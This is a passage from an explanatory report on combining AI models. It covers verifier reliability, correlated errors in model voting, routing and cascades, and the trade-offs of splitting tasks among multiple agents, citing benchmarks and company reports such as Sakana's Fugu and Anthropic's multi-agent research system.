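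This is good evidence that weak parts can match a stronger model's ordinary performance when their verdicts are combined well, but the method works better on some tasks than others. Using the Weaver data, Iyengar found that the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A single call to a randomly chosen judge did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

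Weaver's estimates assume that verifiers err independently, but verifiers often make the same mistakes. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, at least six of eight model judges accepted the answer. As a result, replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine changed the success rate by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points. Extra votes raise the highest success rate a system can reach only if they lower the ratio of wrong to right answers accepted. On GPQA, the vote did filter out wrong answers, and nine calls added 4.8 points when the system had 64 attempts to choose from.

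A verifier can share mistakes with the generator as well as with other verifiers. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding a misleading sentence to programming tasks without changing what the program had to do. A model wrote 64 candidate programs, and the system chose among them using tests that a model had also written from the misleading description. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the system chose a correct program for 72% of tasks, down from 86% without the sentence. In 12% of tasks, up from 5%, it chose a wrong program even though a correct one was available.

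The misleading sentence also affected the tests, which contained fewer inputs that contradicted it. Removing it from only the verifier's instructions reduced the number of bad choices. He and colleagues found that more programs or tests from the same source recovered little, while a check that did not depend on the false premise recovered much more. This is a reason to give a composed system's verifier the original document or code instead of another component's summary of it.

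Verifiers also reject good work. On SWE-bench Verified, a later set of software problems, Iyengar found that an agent with one attempt per problem solved 32.5% without a verifier and 25.1% when a model judge had to approve the fix. The rate fell because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. A strict verifier is therefore useful only if the system can retry after a rejection.

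### Rare flaws and false alarms

False alarms are a greater problem in security work because almost all the code a detector examines is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw, and a detector flags 90% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones. It finds 9 of the 10 flaws but also flags about 500 of the 9,990 sound functions. Only 9 of the roughly 509 flagged functions have a flaw, so its precision is about 2%. If an engineer spends an hour checking each flagged function, finding a real flaw takes more than 56 hours on average.

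If a second check of the same quality examines only the flagged functions, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it keeps about 8 of the 9 real flaws and 25 of the 500 false alarms, which raises precision to about 24%. A third independent check would raise precision to about 85%. But each check misses a tenth of the real flaws it examines, so only about 7 of the original 10 would remain after all three.

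If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, it flags the same 509 functions and adds nothing. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If any similar detector would flag 100 of the 500 false alarms, those 100 remain after every further check, and precision cannot exceed about 8%. Such overlap is likely when detectors flag code that merely resembles a known flaw, as some small models do with code that a programmer has already repaired.

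Companies often report false alarms as a share of findings, which can make a detector sound worse than it is. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* describes a false-positive rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is probably the share of reported bugs that were not real, which would mean a precision of about 70%. To reach that precision in the 10,000-function example while finding 9 flaws, a detector could wrongly flag only about 4 of the 9,990 sound functions, a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

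### Which tasks have reliable checks

The table ranks common verifiers by how much a pass establishes.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | Main weakness | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | The statement itself may be wrong | Formal mathematics, some critical software |
| Crash detector | The program fails on a particular input | Misses flaws that cause no crash | Memory errors in compiled programs |
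| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Misses untested cases | Bug fixing, programming contests |
| Model judge | Another model rates the answer as good | May accept plausible errors | Almost any task, including reports and design reviews |

Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which people or models still have to write. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, warns that formal methods can fail if the specifications or assumptions are wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports that one part of the specification was incorrect in libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, so this is one side's account.

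Crash detectors give few false alarms because anyone can run the same input again and see the program fail. But they miss flaws that cause no crash, such as one that lets a customer read another customer's invoices. A crash alone also does not prove that an attacker could exploit the bug that caused it.

Test suites can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct, sometimes because they allowed only one of several valid outputs.

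Model judges are the most widely available verifiers but the least dependable. *UniScale* (2026) found, in 105,840 samples, that a model verifier scored a random right answer above a random wrong one about 81% of the time. That is useful for choosing between two drafts, but far too weak for finding 10 flaws among 10,000 functions. Tools can improve a weak judge, for instance by running a calculation that the model would otherwise do itself. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simple case with two equally likely answers, that having the verifier reject more of the wrong answers always improves the choice among repeated attempts.

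Most complex tasks have some parts that can be checked reliably and others that can't. In a market report, for example, a program can recalculate the totals and confirm that each quotation appears in its source, but whether the conclusion is sensible is a matter of judgment. A composed system is more reliable when its weak components tend to fail on the parts it can check.

### Cisco's specification for security agents

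A designer can sometimes make a task easier to check by changing the form of the answer. For example, "this function looks unsafe" is hard to verify, but another component can run the program to test the claim that a name longer than 256 bytes makes the function write past the end of its buffer.

The networking company Cisco built its Foundry Security Spec around this idea. The spec, released in May 2026, is a blueprint for groups of agents that search software for flaws. According to Axios, the spec describes a frontier model's claims about vulnerabilities as "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Cisco's researchers got better results when they required models to make their claims checkable and then check them than when they told the models to be more careful.

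Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* describes a system with eight agent roles and about 130 requirements. A detector searches the code for possible flaws, a triager sorts them and a validator tests those that remain. Other agents map the code and track how much of it the system has examined. The system records each finding from detection to publication. It stops only when it has covered a set minimum of the code and further searching yields too little to justify the cost.

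Cisco left the implementation to its users. *Sentinel Constitution*, an outside developer's adaptation of Cisco's principles, sets strict checks. Every finding must cite code that exists, and an agent's confidence in its own finding does not count as evidence. The system may label a flaw as exploited only after an independent agent has reproduced the attack on a running copy of the software.

Cisco says each of the specification's eleven principles came from a failure in its own systems, but its announcement gives no detection or false-positive rates. The specification is therefore evidence of what one company found necessary in practice, but not of how much the checks help. It works with any model, and Cisco had frontier models in mind when it warned about unreviewed output. The security company XBOW found that Anthropic's Mythos model was worse at validating exploits than at auditing source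 code, so a strong model may also benefit greatly from the same checks.

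## Whether several models together can outperform the best one

When a task has no reliable verifier, a system can still ask several models and keep the most common answer. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make errors independently, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two are right on 44.1%. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Five such models reach 84%, and it takes nine to pass 90%.

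| Each voter's accuracy | 3 voters | 9 voters | 21 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 83% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 17% |

On yes-or-no questions, extra votes make the result worse if the voters are usually wrong. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several answers.

Voting also works badly when one model is much better than the others. If one model is right 90% of the time, two are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. For the vote to beat the strong model alone, the weaker models would each have to be right more than 75% of the time.

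### Models that make the same mistakes

Real models do not err independently. Suppose every model gets the same 20% of questions wrong and errs independently on 12.5% of the rest. Each model is still right 70% of the time, but a majority vote of three models is right only 77% of the time, a vote of nine is right just under 80% of the time, and adding more models can never raise accuracy above 80%.

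*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. When two of the 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

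*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that flawed test questions explained some of this agreement. All 37 models in the study failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, and on seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues' measure shows only whether wrong votes fall on the same answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much accuracy a panel loses when they do, using nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

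Kohli also expressed the loss as a number of effective votes, k/(1+(k−1)φ), where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine voters and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such voters would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

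The right answer in these tests was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose, so on disputed items some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂)). For two models that each err 10% of the time, this chance is 1% if their errors are independent, 3.3% if ρ is 0.26 and 4.2% if ρ is 0.36.

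Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report those two correlations in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* as averages for pairs from different families and pairs from the same family. They tested 15 open-weight models with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With a second kind of probe, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's accuracy usually matters more than who made it when choosing one to check another's work.

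### The limit on choosing among answers

Voting, routing and cascading systems all return an answer that one of their member models gave. If every member is wrong, the system is wrong too, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1−β, where β is the share of questions that all members get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) estimated this limit for current models.

| Task | Models | Best single model | Questions all models failed | Highest possible accuracy |
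|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA Diamond) | 52 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

The shares in the fourth column are based on only 17 mathematics problems and 5 programming problems. The science result also depends on the multiple-choice format, because at least one of 52 models is likely to guess the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

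The correlation between pairs of models does not determine β. Suppose three models each fail half of all questions, and any two of them fail together on a quarter. All three might fail on that same quarter, or there might be no question that all three fail. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both cases, but the limit is 75% in the first and 100% in the second. A designer therefore has to test all the models on the same questions and count the questions that every model fails.

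The systems Chen tested fell far short of the limit. Across all 455 possible trios from a group of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on an easier mix. On the easier mix, a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points, but Chen's best trained router beat it by about half a point, which was within the margin of error. When GPT-5-mini acted as the router, with a description of each model's strengths, it sent every question to the model that was best overall. Chen concluded that when strong models disagree, a question's wording is little help in predicting which one will get it right.

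### What merging can add

A system that writes a new answer from parts of several answers is not subject to this limit. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove theorems about this kind of merging for copies of a single model. They describe an output by how much it has of each quality, such as the share of a reading list on each topic. The model can produce only certain combinations of qualities, and the designer's prompts can reward only broad features that each cover several qualities. Each copy produces whatever its prompt rewards most, within a fixed budget.

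The theorems allow merging to help in only three ways, and small examples show how each works.

Feasibility expansion produces an output that no single copy of a model could produce. Suppose a model always adds an equal amount of error to the useful content it writes, and the error can be of two kinds. One copy returns useful content with the first kind of error, and another returns the same content with the second kind. Keeping only what the two outputs share leaves only the useful content.

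Support expansion combines narrow outputs into a broader one. Suppose a designer wants a reading list split equally between complexity theory and macroeconomics, but can ask only for "computer science theory" and "economics". Mechanism design, a field that draws on both subjects, counts 0.6 towards each. The equal split scores 0.5 on each subject and a list about mechanism design scores 0.6 on each, so the mechanism design list scores higher under any prompt that rewards both. The designer can get the wanted list by asking one copy of the model for each subject and merging the results.

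Binding-set contraction applies when the model could produce the wanted output, but no available prompt elicits it. Suppose a model can pad an answer only in proportion to the answer's substance, and every prompt rewards padding more than substance. Each copy of the model will then pad as much as it can. If two copies use different kinds of padding, the designer can again keep only what their answers share.

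Feasibility expansion always gives the designer something new, but the other two methods sometimes don't. If the model has no limits of its own, keeping only the content that the outputs share adds nothing, though combining narrow outputs can still make up for crude prompts.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also tested the reading-list example on GPT-4o-mini. The merged list was 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest list from a single prompt was 74% complexity theory with no macroeconomics. But when the prompt could name the two narrow topics, a single copy of the model produced an even split, so better prompting would have removed the need to merge. In another test, on blockchain papers, merging reduced the share of unwanted papers on distributed systems from 39% to 22%, even though the prompts could name every topic. This is some evidence, though only from a toy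 task, that merging can also overcome a model's own limits.

The theorems assume that a copy always gives the same output for the same prompt, so they do not cover random errors, which are the kind that voting can reduce.

### Varied models or more samples from the best one

Adding identical agents soon stops helping because they keep producing the same evidence. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes this in terms of "effective channels", meaning independent sources of relevant information. If each channel supplies a share α of the information still missing, K channels leave at most (1−α)ᴷ of the original uncertainty. With α at 0.5, one channel leaves at most half and four leave at most about 6%. Sixteen agents that reason in the same way may provide little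 more information than one channel.

The experiments tested three small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, while varied groups improved up to about eight. Two agents with different models and different assigned roles scored 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical agents.

But the 65.3% is an average over groups that were each built from one of the three models, including the weakest, so beating it does not show that a mixed team beats the best model. Variety did not always help, either. On one science test, giving debating agents different roles made their reasoning more varied but slightly lowered their accuracy.

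*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) described a system in which six open-weight models answer a question, and further layers of models rewrite the answers using all the previous ones. With three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4-based judge compares answers with reference answers. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, scored lower, and the result became a standard argument for mixing models.

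Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the six models with six samples from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B. With two layers and the same model merging the answers, this version scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixed team and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. Merging several answers therefore helped, but including weaker models reduced the gain. The weakest of the six scored only 25.4% on its own.

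Li and colleagues also tried three specialist models, one each for general knowledge, mathematics and code. For each subject, six samples from the best specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tested. Even on a combined test built to favour mixing, only two mixtures beat repeated sampling, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. In more than 200 experiments, both quality and variety helped, but the results depended more on quality.

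These findings are compatible if variety helps mainly among models of similar ability. Chen tested this with models whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5%. Three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. The evidence gives little reason to expect a team of clearly weaker models to beat a frontier model by voting, and a developer that has the frontier model can also sample it repeatedly.

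### Three models searching the same code

A search for software flaws has many right answers, so a system can keep everything any model finds instead of taking a vote. In November 2026 the security company Echo tested how much this adds (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, searched the same three open-source projects with the same harness. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and problems an attacker could not reach.

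Of the 121 issues, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. Each model found about 48 issues on average, or 39% of the combined list. A majority vote would have discarded the 100 issues that only one model found.

Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the most on one project, and GLM-5.3 found validated issues that both of the others missed. This is strong evidence that several models together find more issues than one run of the best model. The GLM-5.3 search cost about $22, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 for Mythos.

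But Mitchell gives no count for each model, so it is unclear whether the two cheaper models together matched Mythos. Mitchell also makes no comparison with repeated runs of Mythos, which might have found many of the same extra issues. At these prices, one Mythos search costs as much as about 14 GLM searches, so a test with equal budgets could favour either side.

The study also provides little evidence about precision. Low overlap can mean that the code has many flaws and each model finds a few, or that each model raises different false alarms. Echo removed the false positives it identified, but Mitchell does not report how many of the original 446 findings were false positives. Of the 121 remaining issues, the models rated 55 as high or critical, and automated attempts to demonstrate an attack confirmed 31 of these at high severity. The other 24 may be real but less serious. In one widely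 used package, GLM rated an issue critical, Mythos rated it high and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. After testing, Echo rated it low.

### The cost of passing on hard cases

Running every model on every case is expensive, so a cascade may be a better choice. Suppose a model that costs 1 unit per case tries every case first and passes 10% of them to a stronger model that costs 20. The average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units per case, compared with 20 for using only the stronger model. At these prices, the cascade is cheaper as long as it passes on fewer than 95% of cases.

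The hard part is knowing which cases to pass to the strong model. Suppose the cheap model is right on 90 of 100 cases, and the strong model is right on those 90 and on 8 of the other 10. Each of the following cascades passes 10 cases to the strong model and costs 3 units per case.

| Cases passed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exactly the 10 the cheap model got wrong | 98% |
| 5 it got wrong and 5 it got right | 94% |
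| 10 chosen at random | 90.8% |

Chen measured the same effect with GPT-5-nano as the cheap model and Claude Opus 4.8 as the strong one. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the cascade sent the question to Opus if the answers disagreed. Agreement between the answers ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 90% of the time. The cascade was about 12 percentage points more accurate than sending questions to Opus at random for the same cost. When Chen added noise to the agreement signal until it was almost useless, the advantage shrank to about 1 point.

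Disagreement between samples is a less reliable sign that a case needs a stronger model when the task is to find flaws. A model that overlooks a flaw may call the function safe in all five samples, so the cases that most need a stronger model can look easy. A designer can instead divide the work between models in advance, as Microsoft does with two models in MDASH, so that the system does not have to judge how hard each case is.

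### How Sakana's Fugu combines models

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, trains language models to manage other models. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two such managing models, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. The models they manage include Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, but a user sends requests to Fugu as if it were a single model.

Fugu is a router that sends each request to one worker. It chooses the worker using a small addition to a language model, which scores each worker based on the model's internal state. This adds little delay because Fugu does not have to write any text to choose. On a long task, it can choose a different worker at each turn.

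Sakana AI ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers and trained Fugu to prefer the workers that had done best on each kind of question. The company then tried many small variations of Fugu on complete coding tasks and moved Fugu's settings towards those of the variations that finished the most tasks. In this second stage, Fugu learned that some models plan well but are less reliable at editing files or using tools.

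Fugu-Ultra is an orchestrator that writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it gives a worker an instruction and specifies which earlier results that worker can see. Workers cannot see each other's actions unless the plan allows it, because Sakana AI found that otherwise the first worker's approach determined what all the later ones did. In training, a plan scored 0 if the system could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right.

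The table compares both systems with whichever of the three named workers scored best on each test.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
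| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Finding details in long texts (MRCRv2) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

On the report's 11 tests, Fugu-Ultra beat the best worker on seven, tied on one and lost on three, with an average lead of about 1.5 points. No single worker was best on every test, and Fugu-Ultra averaged about 4 points more than either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. It is therefore more useful to someone who would otherwise use one model for everything than to someone who already knows which model suits the task.

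Chen found that routers achieve almost nothing, but those routers received only the question. Fugu can also use what has happened so far in the task, which may explain its gain on Terminal Bench. There it alternated between workers, using GPT-5.5 for much of the work and Opus 4.8 at critical points in debugging.

Most of the workers' scores in this comparison come from their own developers, who may have used different harnesses. Sakana AI also did not run any worker alone with as many attempts as Fugu-Ultra, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. In a more controlled experiment, Fugu-Ultra and three frontier models each made 123 attempts to improve the training of a small language model, using the same harness. Fugu-Ultra had the lowest average error over three runs, at 0.9774 compared with 0.9781 for the next best system, but individual runs varied by more than that difference.

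Sakana AI also reports that both Fugu models beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, although neither was among the workers. This is direct evidence that a composed system can match a stronger model that it cannot call, but scores on that test are close to 100%, which leaves the stronger model little room to pull ahead. The named workers were also among the best models on public sale, so the result shows what a company can do by combining its rivals' leading products, but not that weak models can do the same.

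## What is gained and lost when agents divide a task

With a vote or a router, every model that works on a question sees all of it. An orchestrator gives each worker only part of the task, so the system can read and do more at once than a single model could. Whether this helps depends on whether the task can be divided and the parts can be put back together intact, which are the first and third premises.

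### Which tasks divide well

A task is decomposable to the extent that a worker can do one part without knowing what happens in the others. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores orchestrators' plans in a simulator, represents a task as a graph. Each point is a subtask, and an arrow from one subtask to another means the second needs the result of the first. The longest chain of arrows sets the shortest possible finishing time, however many workers there are.

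Suppose a reviewer wants summaries of 20 papers, which take an hour each, and then an overview, which takes another hour. One worker would need 21 hours, but 20 workers can write the summaries at the same time and finish everything in two hours, the shortest time possible. If the task is instead a chain of 21 one-hour subtasks, each needing the result of the one before, extra workers save no time. Ren and colleagues measure this difference by finding the smallest number of workers that achieves 99% of the possible time saving and dividing it by the number of subtasks. This gives 20/21, or 0.95, for the review and 1/21, or 0.05, for the chain.

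The quality of the result also depends on how much information the agents have to pass to each other. At one extreme, the parts of the task are independent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives the example of finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index. Each worker needs only the question and the name of a company, and it returns a list of people. If there are 60 companies, and a worker reads 10,000 tokens about each and returns 100, the orchestrator receives 6,000 tokens instead of 600,000. The workers leave out details such as the directors' careers and salaries, which the answer does not need.

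Changes to a shared codebase are harder to divide because the parts are linked. Suppose three workers are changing the code of an online shop, and one switches the stored prices from pounds to pence. The workers responsible for refunds and invoices need to know the new unit and which old records still use pounds. The report "updated price storage, all tests pass" is accurate but omits both facts, so a customer who paid £20 may get a refund of £2,000. The worker that wrote the report could have included the unit, but only if it knew that someone else's code relied on it.

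Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of work whose parts depend on each other, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those using Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. All the games were bad, regardless of the model used or how Anthropic organised the groups.

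In the hardest cases, the answer depends on an insight that no single part of the task contains. Suppose four managers are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of the first candidate, and each also knows one strength of the second that the others do not. Each manager sees three strengths against one and prefers the first candidate, although the second has four. If the managers report only their preferences, they unanimously choose the wrong person. To choose correctly, they have to share the strengths that only they know about, which a summary of their views would leave out.

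Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions of this kind, with 400 trials per model. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Dividing the information made the results worse even for the best model, on a problem small enough for one agent to handle.

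Whether dividing a task helps depends on the type of task. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports that a central orchestrator improved results by 81% on financial analysis, which could be divided among worker agents. On step-by-step planning, every multi-agent design tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

### What a handover loses

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, to explain why dividing a task can do harm. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that workers write from C. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than C does. Formally, I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. An agent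 with C could write M itself and answer from that, so the lowest possible error rate with C is never higher than with M.

The inequality assumes ideal readers, but real models use long or confusing inputs imperfectly. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing words in the input with random ones. A single Qwen3-30B agent did better than a pipeline of the same model when 30% of the words were replaced, but the pipeline was clearly better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. The inequality also assumes the workers learn nothing beyond C, but workers that search the web or run programs can bring in information the single agent never had.

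A short message can help when most of the material is irrelevant. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a worker that reads a customer's full order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. If the customer asks where a parcel is, the status and delivery date are enough. But if she then mentions that this is the third broken kettle she has received, the main agent cannot connect her complaint to the earlier replacements in her order history unless it requests those records.

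In OrchBench, a plan must specify which results go to which agent and what share of each result to keep. Results vary in how well they survive compression, and each agent can hold only a limited number of tokens. If the plan leaves out a necessary transfer, the simulator halves the quality of that input. Ren and colleagues found that preserving important information mattered more than adding agents. The advantage of several agents over one was 0.302 on the benchmark's scale when each agent could hold 16,000 tokens, but only 0.007 when each could hold 128,000. If real systems behave the same way, much of the benefit of dividing a task comes from getting around a small context limit, and it shrinks as models become able to handle longer inputs.

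The simulator is only a rough guide to real systems. Across six models, its scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of real runs, but when a single model was left out, the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.95 depending on which one.

### Anthropic's research system

The best-known evidence for dividing work comes from a research system that Anthropic described in 2025. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan so that it isn't lost if the context passes 200,000 tokens and is cut off. The lead agent then starts workers, usually three to five, which search in parallel and return their findings. It combines the results and decides whether to start more workers. A final agent matches each claim to its source.

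With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic gives only this relative gain, not the underlying scores. The system did best on broad questions such as the one about board members, where the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed to find the answer.

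The system also used far more computation. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, while a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. Anthropic attributed most of the benefit to these extra tokens. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

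The 80% and 90.2% figures come from different tests, so they cannot be combined to say that tokens explain 80% of the gain. A correlation between tokens and success also does not establish that more tokens would have helped a particular agent. Anthropic does not report the direct test, which would be to give a single Opus 4 agent nearly four times as many tokens. Opus 4 also led the system, so the result shows what cheaper worker agents add to a strong model, but not whether they could replace it.

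Much of the engineering went into how the lead agent assigns work to the others. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 workers for simple questions. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic taught the lead agent to give each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks suit such systems poorly because they have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

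### What remains when budgets are equal

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Each question required linking several facts, such as who directed a film and where that director was born. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential pipeline | Debate between agents |
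|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every limit except 100 tokens, which was too few for any design to reason usefully. It also used fewer of the tokens available to it. This is good evidence that adding agents does not by itself improve reasoning. But the questions were short and the agents had no tools, so the test did not measure the main benefit of Anthropic's system, the ability to search and read more material.

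Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested agents that did use tools. In about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations with an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, they compared a single agent with a team built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database, and a third advised on company policy. They capped the number of tokens the team could write, based on the single agent's use. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it was 28 percentage points behind on average. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

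The size of the loss is partly due to a design fault. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A better-built team would probably have lost by less. But the fault is also a realistic example of a handover problem, which cannot arise when a single agent has the tool descriptions in its own context.

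Other experiments found gains that a larger budget did not explain. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data analysis, an orchestrated version of GPT-5.5 made 4 to 16 times as many model calls as the ordinary agent. The researchers then made the ordinary agent use as many calls before they accepted its answer, but it still did not match the orchestrated version's gain. They credited the remaining gain to a planner that asked for specific evidence and specialists that had to return it. Models that already investigated thoroughly on their own changed little under orchestration.

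*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) provides similar evidence. On one business platform, a planner and an executor with the same model and tools did better than a single agent on 24 tasks, 13 of them from templates labelled hard. The planner helped by exploring the system before it wrote a plan. A good harness could require a single agent to explore first too, so this part of the gain may not need a second agent.

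Anthropic's later experiment on software flaws separates the effect of coordination from the effect of letting agents choose where to look. Independent agents using Claude Mythos Preview each searched an assigned part of the code and found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the independent agents. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the group's flaws were outside it. Anthropic considered the two methods comparable within the core code. The methods had only 12 flaws in common, so together they found more than either did alone.

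Dividing a task among agents therefore loses most of its advantage over a single model with the same budget when the question fits comfortably in one model's context. It can still handle more material than one context can hold, finish sooner, and make a model investigate when it would otherwise answer too early.

### Why multi-agent systems fail

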